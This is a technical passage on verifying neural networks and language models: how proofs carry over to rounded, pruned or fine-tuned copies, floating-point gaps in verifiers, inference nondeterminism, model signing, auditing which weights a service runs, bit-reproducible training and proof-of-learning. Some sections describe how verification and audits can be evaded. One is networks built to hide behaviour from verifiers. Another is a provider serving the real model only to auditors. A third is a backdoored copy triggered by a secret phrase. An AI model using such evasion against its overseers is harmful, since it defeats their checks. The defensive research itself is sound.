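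A model can also change a lot while its test score stays almost the same. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) describes small networks that classify rice grains with about 93 percent accuracy. After 90 percent of the neurons were removed and the rest were trained for five more passes over the data, accuracy was back at 92 to 93 percent.

In the last case, the file hasn't changed, but a different kernel may add numbers in a different order and return a different answer. None of the relations between files covers this difference, because it arises when the model runs.

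### Which proofs carry over

A proof of a property P carries from one model to another only if the relation between them preserves P. Writing w ~ w′ for "w and w′ stand in the relation", this means:

if w ~ w′ and w has P, then w′ has P, for all w and w′.

Format conversion and reordering preserve the property that every weight lies between −1 and 1, because they leave the individual numbers unchanged. But two models that compute the same function can differ in this property. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights going into a neuron by 10 and dividing those coming out by 10 doesn't change the function, but it may put some of the weights outside the range.

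A network is robust at a given image if it assigns the same class to every image within a small distance of it. Robustness depends only on the function the network computes, so reordering and rescaling preserve it in exact arithmetic. Two networks that give the same answers on a test set can still differ in robustness, because the property covers infinitely many images and the test set contains only some of them.

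If a theorem guarantees P for every model that a training procedure can produce, it generally doesn't cover a copy rounded to 4 bits, because the procedure couldn't have produced those weights. The developer can add the rounding to the procedure as a final step, but then has to prove the theorem for the longer procedure. Differential privacy is an exception. It needs no new proof, because anything computed from the output of a private procedure, without going back to the data, is at least as private as that output. A rounded copy therefore keeps the guarantee. A fine-tuned copy also keeps it for the original records, but the guarantee doesn't protect the records used for fine-tuning.

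If the relation doesn't preserve P, someone has to prove P again for the new model. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) that existing complete verifiers, which either prove a property or find a counterexample, have to start from scratch after even a slight change to the weights. They add that developers therefore still judge trained networks mainly by test accuracy.

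Their tool, IVAN, uses the old proof to find the new one faster. A verifier first tries to bound the network's output over all permitted inputs. If the bound is too loose, it picks a neuron and splits the inputs into those that make the neuron's weighted sum negative and those that don't, then handles each case separately. It keeps splitting until it has settled every case, which produces a tree of cases. IVAN starts the new proof from the old tree after removing splits that helped little. In a small worked example, this reduced the number of bounds to compute from nine to three. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times faster than starting over on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

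Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old and new trees are identical if the weights change by less than a certain bound. Larger changes often leave much of a proof intact. *MUC-G4* (2025), which reuses a different part of the old proof, found that a relatively large share of that part remained valid for rounded copies, while pruning (removing weights or neurons) could disturb it more. In both methods the verifier still checks the new network, so similarity between the two models saves time, but the result doesn't depend on it.

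### The margin argument

A proof can cover nearby models without a new verification if it has room to spare. Suppose P requires some score s(x, w) to stay above zero for every input x in a given set, and a proof shows that it is always at least m for the weights w. The number m is the margin. Suppose also that the score changes by at most L times the change in the weights:

|s(x, w′) − s(x, w)| ≤ L · ‖w′ − w‖.

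Then the score of the new model is at least m − L · ‖w′ − w‖, which is positive whenever

‖w′ − w‖ < m / L.

With m = 0.5 and L = 200, the proof covers every model within a distance of 0.0025 of the original, however that model was produced, including by rounding, fine-tuning or a repeated training run.

In a classifier, the relevant score is the correct class's lead over its closest rival. An error can lower the correct class's output and raise the rival's, so the lead can shrink by as much as twice the largest change in any output. If L limits the change in each output rather than in the lead, the safe distance falls to 0.00125. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this factor of two to carry a robustness proof from a pruned network, which is easier to verify, back to the original. This requires a known limit on how much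 the two networks' outputs differ anywhere in the region of interest. If that limit is 0.1, the pruned network needs a lead of more than 0.2.

### Chains of small changes

Being within a tolerance isn't transitive. Model A can be within the tolerance of B, and B within the tolerance of C, while A and C are further apart than the tolerance. Suppose a checker accepts any update that moves the weights by at most 0.001, and the proof covers models within 0.0025 of the original. Three updates of 0.001 in the same direction move the weights by 0.003. The checker accepts each update, but the proof doesn't cover the third model.

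*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) makes the same distinction for functions. Strict equality of two networks on all inputs is transitive, but approximate equality may not be. Small differences on tests can also add up. A model whose outputs change on 1 percent of test cases with each update can differ from the original on 10 percent after ten updates.

The remedy is to compare each new version with the model in the proof instead of with the version before it. If the original weights are no longer available, one can add up the distances of all the updates and stop relying on the proof when the total reaches 0.0025. This is cautious because updates in different directions partly cancel. The same problem affects proof-of-learning, a method covered later, which accepts repeated training steps within a tolerance.

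### Why useful values of L are hard to obtain

The argument gets weaker as L grows, and the values of L that one can prove for deep networks tend to be enormous. In a chain of 20 layers with one weight each, all equal to 2, an input of 1 gives an output of 2²⁰. Changing one weight by δ changes the output by 2¹⁹ · δ, or 524,288 · δ, so a change of about one millionth in a single weight is enough to use up a margin of 0.5.

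Real networks are usually less sensitive than this, but that is difficult to prove. The simplest method bounds the sensitivity by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. The direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, so the product overstates the true sensitivity, typically by more with every layer. The safe distance then becomes too small to be useful.

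L also depends on the weights and the input. If the output is w₁ · w₂ · x, its sensitivity to w₁ is w₂ · x, which grows with the other weight and the input. No single L works for all weights, so a proof has to limit both the inputs and the region of weights. The safe distance is then m / L or the size of that region, whichever is smaller.

Trying many small changes and recording the largest effect gives only a lower bound on L, but the argument needs an upper bound. A change in an untested direction may have a much larger effect, and an attacker would look for such a direction.

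The margin argument is also harder to apply to large models, because the distance ‖w′ − w‖ combines the changes in all the weights. If all 1.61 billion weights of Open-1B moved by the same amount, a total distance of 0.0025 would allow each to move by only 6 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding a single weight of 0.02 to bfloat16 can move it by 6 × 10⁻⁵, about a thousand times as far. Even with L = 200, which would be remarkably low for a model of this size, the argument would not cover a routine change of number format.

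*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on proofs that a language model computed its answers correctly, discusses two methods that check each operation separately against a small tolerance. Such checks might avoid the need for a global L, but neither method comes with a theorem for combining arbitrary tolerances on single operations into a guarantee for a whole transformer, the design behind most language models.

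### Verified networks in floating-point arithmetic

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that this gap could lead two verifiers to certify false claims. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) made the same criticism of the other verifiers they examined.

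Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the exact network. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can return, whatever order the machine adds numbers in. Many verifiers account for their own rounding errors and are theoretically sound. Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, even for a plain sum.

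They also tested the difference in practice by altering a network for recognizing handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of its arithmetic. The same weights classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11 percent in others. None of the ten verifier set-ups they tried detected all the altered networks.

The experiment shows that someone who supplies the weights and knows the deployment environment can hide behaviour from a verifier, which matters when the developer is under suspicion. These networks were constructed deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often a proof fails for an honestly trained network.

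The margin argument also applies here. If rounding can move the score by at most ρ in any order of addition, a proof with a margin greater than ρ carries over to the deployed network. One can build ρ layer by layer from the earlier worst-case rounding bound, which covers all orders, but the result may be very loose. For a network designed to be sensitive to the order, ρ would be large and the proof would correctly fail.

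Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment. If the machine is deterministic and the verifier uses the machine's order of additions, precision and rounding rules, standard interval methods are sound for the deployed network. The proof then covers the weights and one way of running them, so a new GPU or library version may require a new proof. Work on this problem continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

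### The same weights on different servers

The environment can affect a language model's output even without malicious design. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with seven or eight billion weights in 12 configurations, varying the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 prompts). The models always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so in exact arithmetic all 12 configurations would have given the same answers.

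The least stable was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy depended on the number format:

| Number format | AIME'24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points |
| float16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points |
| float32 | 0 | 0.12 points |

The AIME figure is large partly because the benchmark has few problems, each worth 3.3 points. Accuracy was much steadier on MATH500, which has 500 problems, but with bfloat16 more than 90 percent of the answers still diverged at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2 percent with float32.

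The outputs differ because the margin between the two most likely tokens is close to zero. In one example, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. After the models chose different tokens, the rest of their texts differed too. Such near-ties were common for the reasoning models, and a single answer contains thousands of token choices. A proof that a model gives a particular long answer would therefore have almost no margin at some steps.

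Four GPUs generally caused more variation than two, and small batches more than large ones. Users of a shared service control neither the number of GPUs nor the batch size. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes variation on a single GPU to batch size, because the other prompts in a batch can change the order of operations. Batch-invariant kernels address this, though *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that their results still depend on the GPU architecture.

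Yuan and colleagues recommend float32 for single runs, although it doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. They also propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to float32 just before each multiplication. This method uses 34 percent less memory than full float32, and it kept divergence below 3.4 percent. They did not test models with more than 70 billion weights.

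These results also limit the statistical guarantees described earlier. If a developer measures a model's accuracy on two GPUs, the bound, strictly speaking, applies only to that configuration. The correction for other configurations may be small when the test set is large, judging by the MATH500 figures, but someone has to measure it.

### What a signed model file establishes

A user needs to know that a model file is the right one before asking how the model runs. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in 2025.

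The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, recompute the hashes and compare them with the list. The manifest can cover the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. This is useful because the same weights can behave differently with another tokenizer. NVIDIA says it signs all the models it hosts in its NGC Catalog in this format.

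A valid signature shows that the key holder signed exactly these files and that nobody has changed them since. Of the five relations, it guarantees identical files. If a proof names the hash of the weights it covers, a signature lets a user confirm that the downloaded weights match and check who published them. A lossless conversion changes the hash, so the publisher has to sign the new file separately.

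Google (2025) describes signing as a way to verify a model's "integrity and provenance", but provenance here means who published the model, not how it was trained. A publisher can sign a stolen model, or one trained on different data than advertised. Maruseac and colleagues list training data sources and hardware among the details that later versions may include. Signing such details would show that the publisher had claimed them, which could help hold the publisher to account, but not that they were true.

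### Checking which weights a service runs

Many users send prompts to a provider and see only the answers, so they have no model file to hash. The provider may serve a rounded copy to save money, or may make a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2. Some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version in how they used software tools.

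Rounding noise can change an honest provider's answer, so rerunning the prompt and comparing answers isn't enough. One alternative is to compare statistics over many answers, such as the average probability the reference model assigns to the provider's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues show that a provider can pass the average-probability test with a 4-bit copy of the model by adjusting the temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, until the average matches.

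Their own method, Token-DiFR, removes most of that freedom by fixing the random numbers. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A common way to sample adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the logit, T the temperature and gᵢ the noise. If the provider and the client use the same seed, they get the same noise, so only differences in the logits can lead to different tokens. The client runs the reference model once over the provider's whole answer and checks each choice. Suppose the best token has a total of 2.4 in the client's calculation. If the provider chose a token with a total of 2.3, the gap of 0.1 may be rounding. If it chose one with a total of −1, the gap of 3.4 almost certainly isn't. The client then averages the gaps over many tokens, with a cap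 on extreme values.

In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest configurations. The method distinguished 4-bit copies almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A variant that compares compressed internal values detected 4-bit copies from two tokens, but it can't show that the provider sampled the text honestly.

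The client still has to decide which differences are acceptable. For one model, running the correct weights in a different software library caused deviations about as large as the 8-bit change. Karvonen and colleagues excluded that library from their main set of honest configurations, and say the user must decide whether such a difference counts as noise. This decision sets a tolerance, and a provider can make any change that stays within it.

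Token-DiFR requires the client to have the weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for those models. The provider first publishes a hash-based commitment to its full-precision model. An auditor then sends requests that look like ordinary users' requests. For each request, the provider proves cryptographically how far the logits it used were from the committed model's logits on the same tokens, without revealing the weights. Rounding noise produces small, stable distances, and another model usually produces larger ones.

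The auditor checks only a sample. Suppose the provider cheats on 10 percent of requests and the test detects just 1 percent of the dishonest answers, with no false alarms. Each audit has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the provider, so about 3,000 audits give a 95 percent chance of at least one detection. In the prototype, the method reduced the provider's throughput by about 1 percent.

The calculation assumes that the provider can't recognize the auditor. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) addresses a provider that uses the advertised model to answer test queries but serves a different one to users. Its method requires the provider to commit to a record of the model's internal features before the client sends its test query, so the provider can't choose the record to suit the test.

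Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats to save money and so cheats often. If it cheated on one request in 10,000, the same calculation would put the number of audits needed at about three million. A provider that wanted to deceive one particular customer would probably escape notice.

All these tests can miss rare behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found that minor misconfigurations often leave more than 95 percent of tokens unchanged, so detecting them takes many tokens. A copy fine-tuned to misbehave only after a secret phrase could match the reference on every ordinary prompt. A proof about average accuracy may still hold for such a copy. But if the proved property is that the model never gives a certain kind of answer, passing the test doesn't establish that the served model has it.

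## Making training deterministic and reproducible bit for bit

A proof that allows for every machine and every order of addition is often too weak to be useful. Engineers can instead remove the variation, so that the same code, data and seed always give the same weights. How much extra work this takes depends mainly on how much of the environment may still change between runs.

### Why determinism doesn't carry over to other hardware

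A program can be deterministic on every machine and still not be bitwise reproducible. Suppose two GPU models add 1000, 4, 4 and 4, rounding each result to three significant digits. One always adds from left to right and gets 1000. The other always adds the two halves separately, gets 1000 and 8, and rounds their sum to 1010. Each GPU gives the same answer every time and neither is defective, but their answers differ. Repeating a run on the machine that produced it therefore can't show whether the result depends on the hardware.

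Some techniques remove the dependence on one part of the environment and leave the rest:

| Property | What may change without changing the bits |
|---|---|
| Determinism | Only the time of the run and the timing of its threads |
| Batch invariance | How many other examples the GPU processes at the same time |
| Tensor-parallel invariance | How many GPUs share a layer |
| Bitwise reproducibility | The kind of chip |

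Each of the last three can exist without the other two.

### What PyTorch's deterministic mode covers

The simplest step is to switch on the training library's deterministic mode. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, a 2026 paper on controlling the exact results of GPU programs, says that PyTorch's mode replaces operations with deterministic ones, stops with an error if none exists, and guarantees the result only for one PyTorch release on one platform. Hatta reads PyTorch's guidance the same way and adds that a CPU and a GPU are generally not guaranteed to agree exactly. Someone who wants to repeat a run years later therefore has to keep the old software and the right hardware.

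Within those limits, careful settings can be enough to make training reproducible. Hatta cites work by Chen and colleagues, who recorded the random choices made during training, patched the nondeterministic operations, and reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly.

PyTorch's deterministic mode doesn't set the seeds or turn off cuDNN's benchmarking, which have their own settings. It can also fail to cover operations inside the libraries that PyTorch calls. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a study of how language models store earlier text, reports such a case on NVIDIA's GH200 chip. When the researchers repeated a computation within one process, only 30 percent of the positions in the text matched bit for bit, and deterministic mode didn't help. They traced the mismatch to cuDNN's implementation of attention, the operation through which a language model relates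 each token to others. With that implementation disabled, every position matched, even across machines, and generation was no slower. The test used finished models, but it shows why engineers should run the program twice and compare the results instead of relying on a setting.

Communication between machines is another obstacle to bit-for-bit reproducibility, because NVIDIA's communication library sets the order of addition. Donaghy and colleagues found that a sum computed on a single device matched the library's result to about one part in 10¹¹, but not exactly.

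Libraries for CPUs have similar restrictions. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Intel's oneMKL returns identical bits only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay fixed. Intel warns that fixing the type of instructions can more than halve the speed.

### Kernels that ignore the batch size

Running a finished language model is often deterministic without special settings. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical bits when the GPU model, the software, the number format and the division of layers among GPUs stayed the same, except with some kernels that use atomic additions, which have become rare in this kind of software. Changing the number of prompts in a batch could alter the result for the first prompt, but changing the words in the other prompts never did.

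Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the variation in shared servers' answers to the batch size, which depends on how busy a server is. With 200 prompts, each GPU core can compute the whole sum for one prompt. With a single prompt, that approach would leave most cores idle, so the software splits the sum among several cores, which changes how its terms are grouped.

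The remedy is to use the same grouping for every batch size. For matrix multiplication, the lab compiled one kernel configuration and used it for all shapes. Attention was harder because its sums run over all the earlier text, which may be long even when there is only one prompt. Software normally divides the text into as many parts as it needs to keep the cores busy, so it might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 or two of 500. The lab instead fixed the size of the parts, so that 1,000 tokens are always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232, regardless of the server's load.

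To test the method, the lab prompted Qwen3-235B with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

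The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 short answers on one GPU took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel. The lab's matrix multiplication alone was about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's library. The lab had put little effort into speed, and others have since worked on it. *Detent* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, now have batch-invariant modes. *Detent* itself claims to reach nearly the speed of the standard software. It also describes CoRun, a system that leaves the kernels unchanged and pads every generation batch to a fixed size.

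Ordinary pretraining uses a planned batch size, so it can be deterministic without batch invariance. Batch invariance helps reinforcement learning more, because the model generates answers in batches of varying size. If the kernels are batch-invariant and each answer is assigned its own random numbers, the answer depends only on the weights, the prompt and those numbers, not on what else the GPU was processing.

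Thinking Machines Lab also made the generation program and the training program in reinforcement learning compute identical probabilities. In its experiment, training collapsed partway through when the two programs' probabilities differed and the lab did not correct for the difference. Training was stable when the probabilities were identical, and also when they differed but the lab applied a standard statistical correction.

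### One summation tree for any number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels don't help when the number of GPUs sharing a layer changes. Zhang and colleagues solve this with tree-based invariant kernels (TBIK), which add numbers in the same binary tree however many GPUs take part. For the four numbers in the example above, the tree is

(1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010.

One GPU can compute the whole expression. Two GPUs can each compute one bracket and then add the results, and four GPUs can each contribute one number. The total is 1010 in every case. A single GPU must also follow the tree, because keeping a running total would give 1000. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to change both the matrix kernel inside each GPU and the all-reduce between GPUs.

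A fixed tree doesn't make the sum exact. The exact total here is 1012, and a different fixed tree could just as consistently give an answer further from that than 1010.

The researchers tested 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. With ordinary kernels, Qwen3-8B produced an average of 12 different outputs per competition mathematics problem, one for each configuration. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average to 7.87, and adding the tree reduced it to 1. The researchers repeated the test on a second type of GPU, but the method doesn't guarantee identical results across GPU types, because the tree fixes the order in which the program combines blocks of a matrix, while each chip's instructions determine the order of additions inside a block.

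Using both methods increased the total running time of Qwen3-8B by 22 to 63 percent on four GPUs. For large batches, the tree-based matrix kernel reached 63 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's library in bfloat16. Zhang and colleagues describe the kernels as a demonstration and say they haven't fully optimized them.

They also used the method for reinforcement learning with a small model, where it made the generation and training programs match exactly. The model then solved 73 percent of school mathematics problems in a test set on the first attempt, compared with 60 percent using ordinary kernels. The exact match follows from the design of the kernels, but the higher score comes from one model and one dataset and may not carry over to others.

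### Ordered gradient sums in attention

The kernels above mainly compute a model's outputs. Training also has a backward pass, which computes the gradients, and making attention deterministic slows that pass the most.

In attention, the program computes a query for each token and compares it with the keys and values of other tokens. To work in parallel, a GPU typically gives each core one block of keys and values, so the gradient for a query needs contributions from many cores. The fastest method uses atomic additions to let each core add its contribution as soon as it is ready, so the order of the additions can vary between runs. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *DASH* that, in ten repeats of the same backward pass, this changed the gradients by up to about 0.0005 on average.

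FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation, has a deterministic mode in which the cores add their contributions in a fixed order. Cores that finish early have to wait, which can reduce the speed of the attention backward pass by up to 37.9 percent. Qiang and colleagues argue that much of this loss comes from poor scheduling. Suppose four cores all process query blocks 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. They finish block 1 at the same time, and three of them have to wait to add their results. The researchers shift the starting points instead:

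| Core | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

No two cores now work on the same query block at once. Block 1 always receives its contributions in the order A, D, C, B, so the sum is deterministic and no core waits.

Most language models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on earlier text, so some cores have much less work than others. For this case, the researchers pair long tasks with short ones. In their simplified model of a GPU, the best schedule takes little more than half as long as FlashAttention-3's deterministic one. The speedup on real GPUs was much smaller, partly because the more complex schedule can need more fast memory than a core has.

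The largest measured speedup of the deterministic backward pass was 1.28 times. This speedup and the 37.9 percent loss are both maximums and may come from different settings, so the remaining loss can't be calculated from them. Complete transformer blocks, which include operations besides attention, ran about 5 percent faster on average with the new schedules than with the old deterministic version. Qiang and colleagues expect determinism to slow the other operations only a little, because large training batches keep a GPU busy without splitting individual sums. The slowdown of a whole training run should therefore be well below 37.9 percent.

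### Deterministic training at large developers

Several of the researchers behind *DASH* work at ByteDance. They say that the 5 percent gain matches their internal experience on thousands of GPUs, and that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4 language models, says the company's kernels are deterministic and batch-invariant throughout pretraining, later training and use of the finished model. DeepSeek's stated reason is that engineers can more easily find the cause of a sudden jump in the loss if they can repeat the computation exactly.

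For attention gradients, DeepSeek gives each core its own memory for contributions, then adds them in a fixed order. This avoids waiting but uses more memory and needs an extra addition step. DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, with the specialized parts spread over many GPUs. In the backward pass, several GPUs may write to the same memory on another GPU, and the positions of their data could depend on the order of arrival. DeepSeek computes the positions in advance and gives each sender a separate area. It also replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own.

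DeepSeek describes the overhead as minimal but publishes no overall figure for it. Outsiders can't repeat the training, since the company has released the weights but not the full training data. The report is good evidence that a large developer considered determinism worth the engineering effort, but weaker evidence about the overhead.

### How Open-1B achieves the same bits on different chips

Open-1B, released in September 2026, goes further than these systems. Its developer, Gensyn, wanted a training step to produce the same bits on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.

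The core of the system is RepOps, a library of mathematical operations that Donaghy and colleagues wrote to give identical results on all three. It adds numbers in the same fixed order on every machine. When a chip could round a multiplication followed by an addition either once or twice, RepOps always rounds twice. It also replaces subnormal numbers with zero on every chip because Apple's GPUs do so. To make different machines agree, the library often can't use features that only some of them have.

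Even an average can differ between machines, because processors divide by the number of terms, whereas NVIDIA's software multiplies by its rounded reciprocal. With three significant digits, 30 / 6 is 5, but 1/6 rounds to 0.167, and 30 × 0.167 gives 5.01. RepOps multiplies by the same stored reciprocal on all machines.

In a few places the library avoids the problem of order by adding whole numbers. Whole-number addition involves no rounding, so any order gives the same total as long as the total doesn't overflow. In the attention backward pass, the library first converts each contribution to a query's gradient into a whole number of tiny fixed units. This conversion rounds each contribution once, and the cores can then add the results in any order.

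RepOps also computes random numbers from the seed and a position:

random number i = f(seed, i).

With this function, any chip can compute the five-millionth random number without computing the ones before it, so the result doesn't depend on how a GPU divides the work. Open-1B generates its starting weights this way. Some low-precision training methods round numbers up or down at random, and Donaghy and colleagues note that these methods can be bitwise reproducible only with a generator of this kind.

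### A data order that doesn't depend on the cluster

In an earlier example, two workers and four workers drew different first batches from the same eight training examples. Open-1B avoids this by fixing the order of the data before dividing it. Random number generators initialized from the seed choose which source supplies the next document and shuffle the documents within each source. The program joins the documents into one long text and cuts it into windows of 4,097 tokens, numbered from 0.

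Each training step uses a fixed range of windows, so the batch contains the same windows however many workers there are. With R workers, worker r takes the windows whose number leaves remainder r when divided by R. For example, if a step uses windows 0 to 3 and there are two workers, worker 0 takes windows 0 and 2, and worker 1 takes windows 1 and 3. If there are four workers, each takes one window.

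Small details can break bit-for-bit reproducibility. Python's built-in hash function can give different values for the same name in different processes, so Donaghy and colleagues hash the names of their data sources with SHA-256 instead.

### Adding gradients in a fixed order

Open-1B trained on six machines with eight GPUs each. Within a machine, the GPUs first exchange pieces of their gradients, which involves only copying. Each GPU then adds the eight contributions for its piece in ascending order of GPU number. Between machines, the gradients g₁ to g₆ combine in pairs:

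((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆).

A single computer can repeat this step by doing the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn and grouping the additions in the same way. This makes an outside audit possible on modest hardware.

The size of the cluster affects how the gradients are grouped when they are added, though not the order of the data. With 24 GPUs instead of 48, each GPU would add up twice as many partial gradients before the exchange, which changes the grouping and can change the rounding. Anyone repeating the run therefore has to imitate the original arrangement of 48 GPUs, whatever hardware they use, so that arrangement is part of the training procedure, along with the code and the seed.

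### The cost of Open-1B's approach

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with an optimized PyTorch version of the same model. The table gives the number of tokens processed per second:

| Machines | PyTorch, bfloat16 | RepOps, bfloat16 | RepOps, int8 | PyTorch speed relative to RepOps int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 | 6.8× |
| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 | 82,700 | 6.5× |
| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 | 159,700 | 5.8× |
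| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 | 5.2× |

The released model used int8, which stores numbers as 8-bit integers for most of the large multiplications. Because int8 is faster than bfloat16, the last column understates how much reproducibility itself slows training. When both used the same number format, PyTorch was 12.2 times faster than RepOps on one machine and 8.8 times faster on six. The ratio is smaller on six machines mainly because the slow network slowed PyTorch more.

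On six machines, RepOps used about 5 percent of the GPUs' theoretical computing power, compared with 27 percent for PyTorch. The fixed-order all-reduce between machines took 3.5 times as long as NVIDIA's, but most of the overhead came from the slower kernels. These figures exclude the hash that the system computed at every step for later audits, which took 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step. Training on 400 billion tokens took 27.8 days in total and would have taken about four days at the measured PyTorch speed.

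Open-1B and the PyTorch version also differed in training loss. The gap grew slowly and reached about 0.2 nats after 400 billion tokens, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 in the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the gap to int8, which they chose because reproducible bfloat16 would have been about 1.6 times slower. This is plausible, since 8-bit numbers are much coarser and changing only the order of additions rarely has such a large effect. But the comparison changed both the library and the number format, and there was no full run with RepOps in bfloat16 to separate their effects.

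The slow kernels also limited how long Open-1B could train. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size, trained on ten times as many tokens and averaged 31.9 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 25.4 for Open-1B.

All these measurements come from Gensyn, which develops methods for verifying training and describes RepOps as proprietary. Gensyn therefore has an interest in showing that reproducible training is practical, though the slowdown it reports does not help that case. The figures also don't show that determinism has to slow training this much. DeepSeek only needs identical results on its own hardware, so it can design fast kernels for that hardware, while RepOps has to produce the same bits on chips with very different designs.

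### What a proof gains

Among the supported machines, bitwise reproducibility removes the environment e from the formula w = A(S, r, e) and leaves only the data S and the seed r:

w = A(S, r).

Procedure A now includes the exact order of every addition and the arrangement of the GPUs. With ordinary deterministic training, the equation holds only for one type of machine with one set of software.

This makes the specification of the program much simpler. If the specification prescribes the tree, the only permitted total of 1000, 4, 4 and 4 is 1010, so one can prove that the total is more than 1005. Privacy proofs no longer have to account for a machine whose order of addition depends on someone's data.

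Reproducible training still involves rounding, so a theorem about exact real numbers doesn't describe the computed weights. Repeated runs make the same rounding errors, but those errors are hard to predict without carrying out the training.

Reproducible training also stops a developer from announcing one seed, training 20 times and choosing among the results, because all 20 runs give the same model. This works only if the developer also commits to everything else that affects the trained model's bits. For Open-1B, that includes the number of GPUs, because training on 24 or 48 could give different models from the same seed.

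### What a fixed result leaves open

Open-1B used a single seed, 42, for all its random choices. Reproducing the training run shows which model this seed gives, but not whether other seeds would give similar models. If a theorem guarantees a property for 95 percent of seeds, 42 may be among the other 5 percent. Programmers often use 42, so it probably wasn't found by searching, but it wasn't drawn at random either.

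Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment showed that deterministic training can also be as unstable as any other. Determinism guarantees that the same starting point leads to the same model, even if the slightest change would lead to a different one.

Exact agreement also doesn't show that the code is correct. In an earlier run of Open-1B, gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues traced this to an error in their int8 attention kernel, which returned a gradient of zero for all the queries. Repeating a step with the same kernel would have given the same wrong gradient, so two machines that agree may have the same bug. To find the error, someone had to notice that training was behaving strangely and compare the code with what it was supposed to compute.

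A property that users care about, such as a low rate of dangerous answers, needs its own proof or test. When training is reproducible bit for bit, every correct run with the same data and seed produces the same model, so a proof or test of that model covers all of those runs.

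## Proof-of-learning: checking a training log by rerunning parts of it

Few developers train with bitwise reproducible software, and even for those who do, repeating a whole run takes a lot of computation. Proof-of-learning avoids both problems by repeating short parts of a run and accepting small differences in the results. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Proof-of-Learning* for two situations. In an ownership dispute, several parties claim the same model, and the one who trained it wants to prove this to a court. In outsourced training, a model's owner divides the work among other people's machines and wants to check that they did it correctly. In both cases, a prover keeps a log during training, and a verifier later reruns parts of the training to check the log.

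### What the log contains

The prover records:

- the weights after every k steps,
- the list of training examples in each batch, for every step,
- a hash of the data in each batch,
- the settings, such as the network design, the optimizer, the step sizes and the method for drawing the starting weights.

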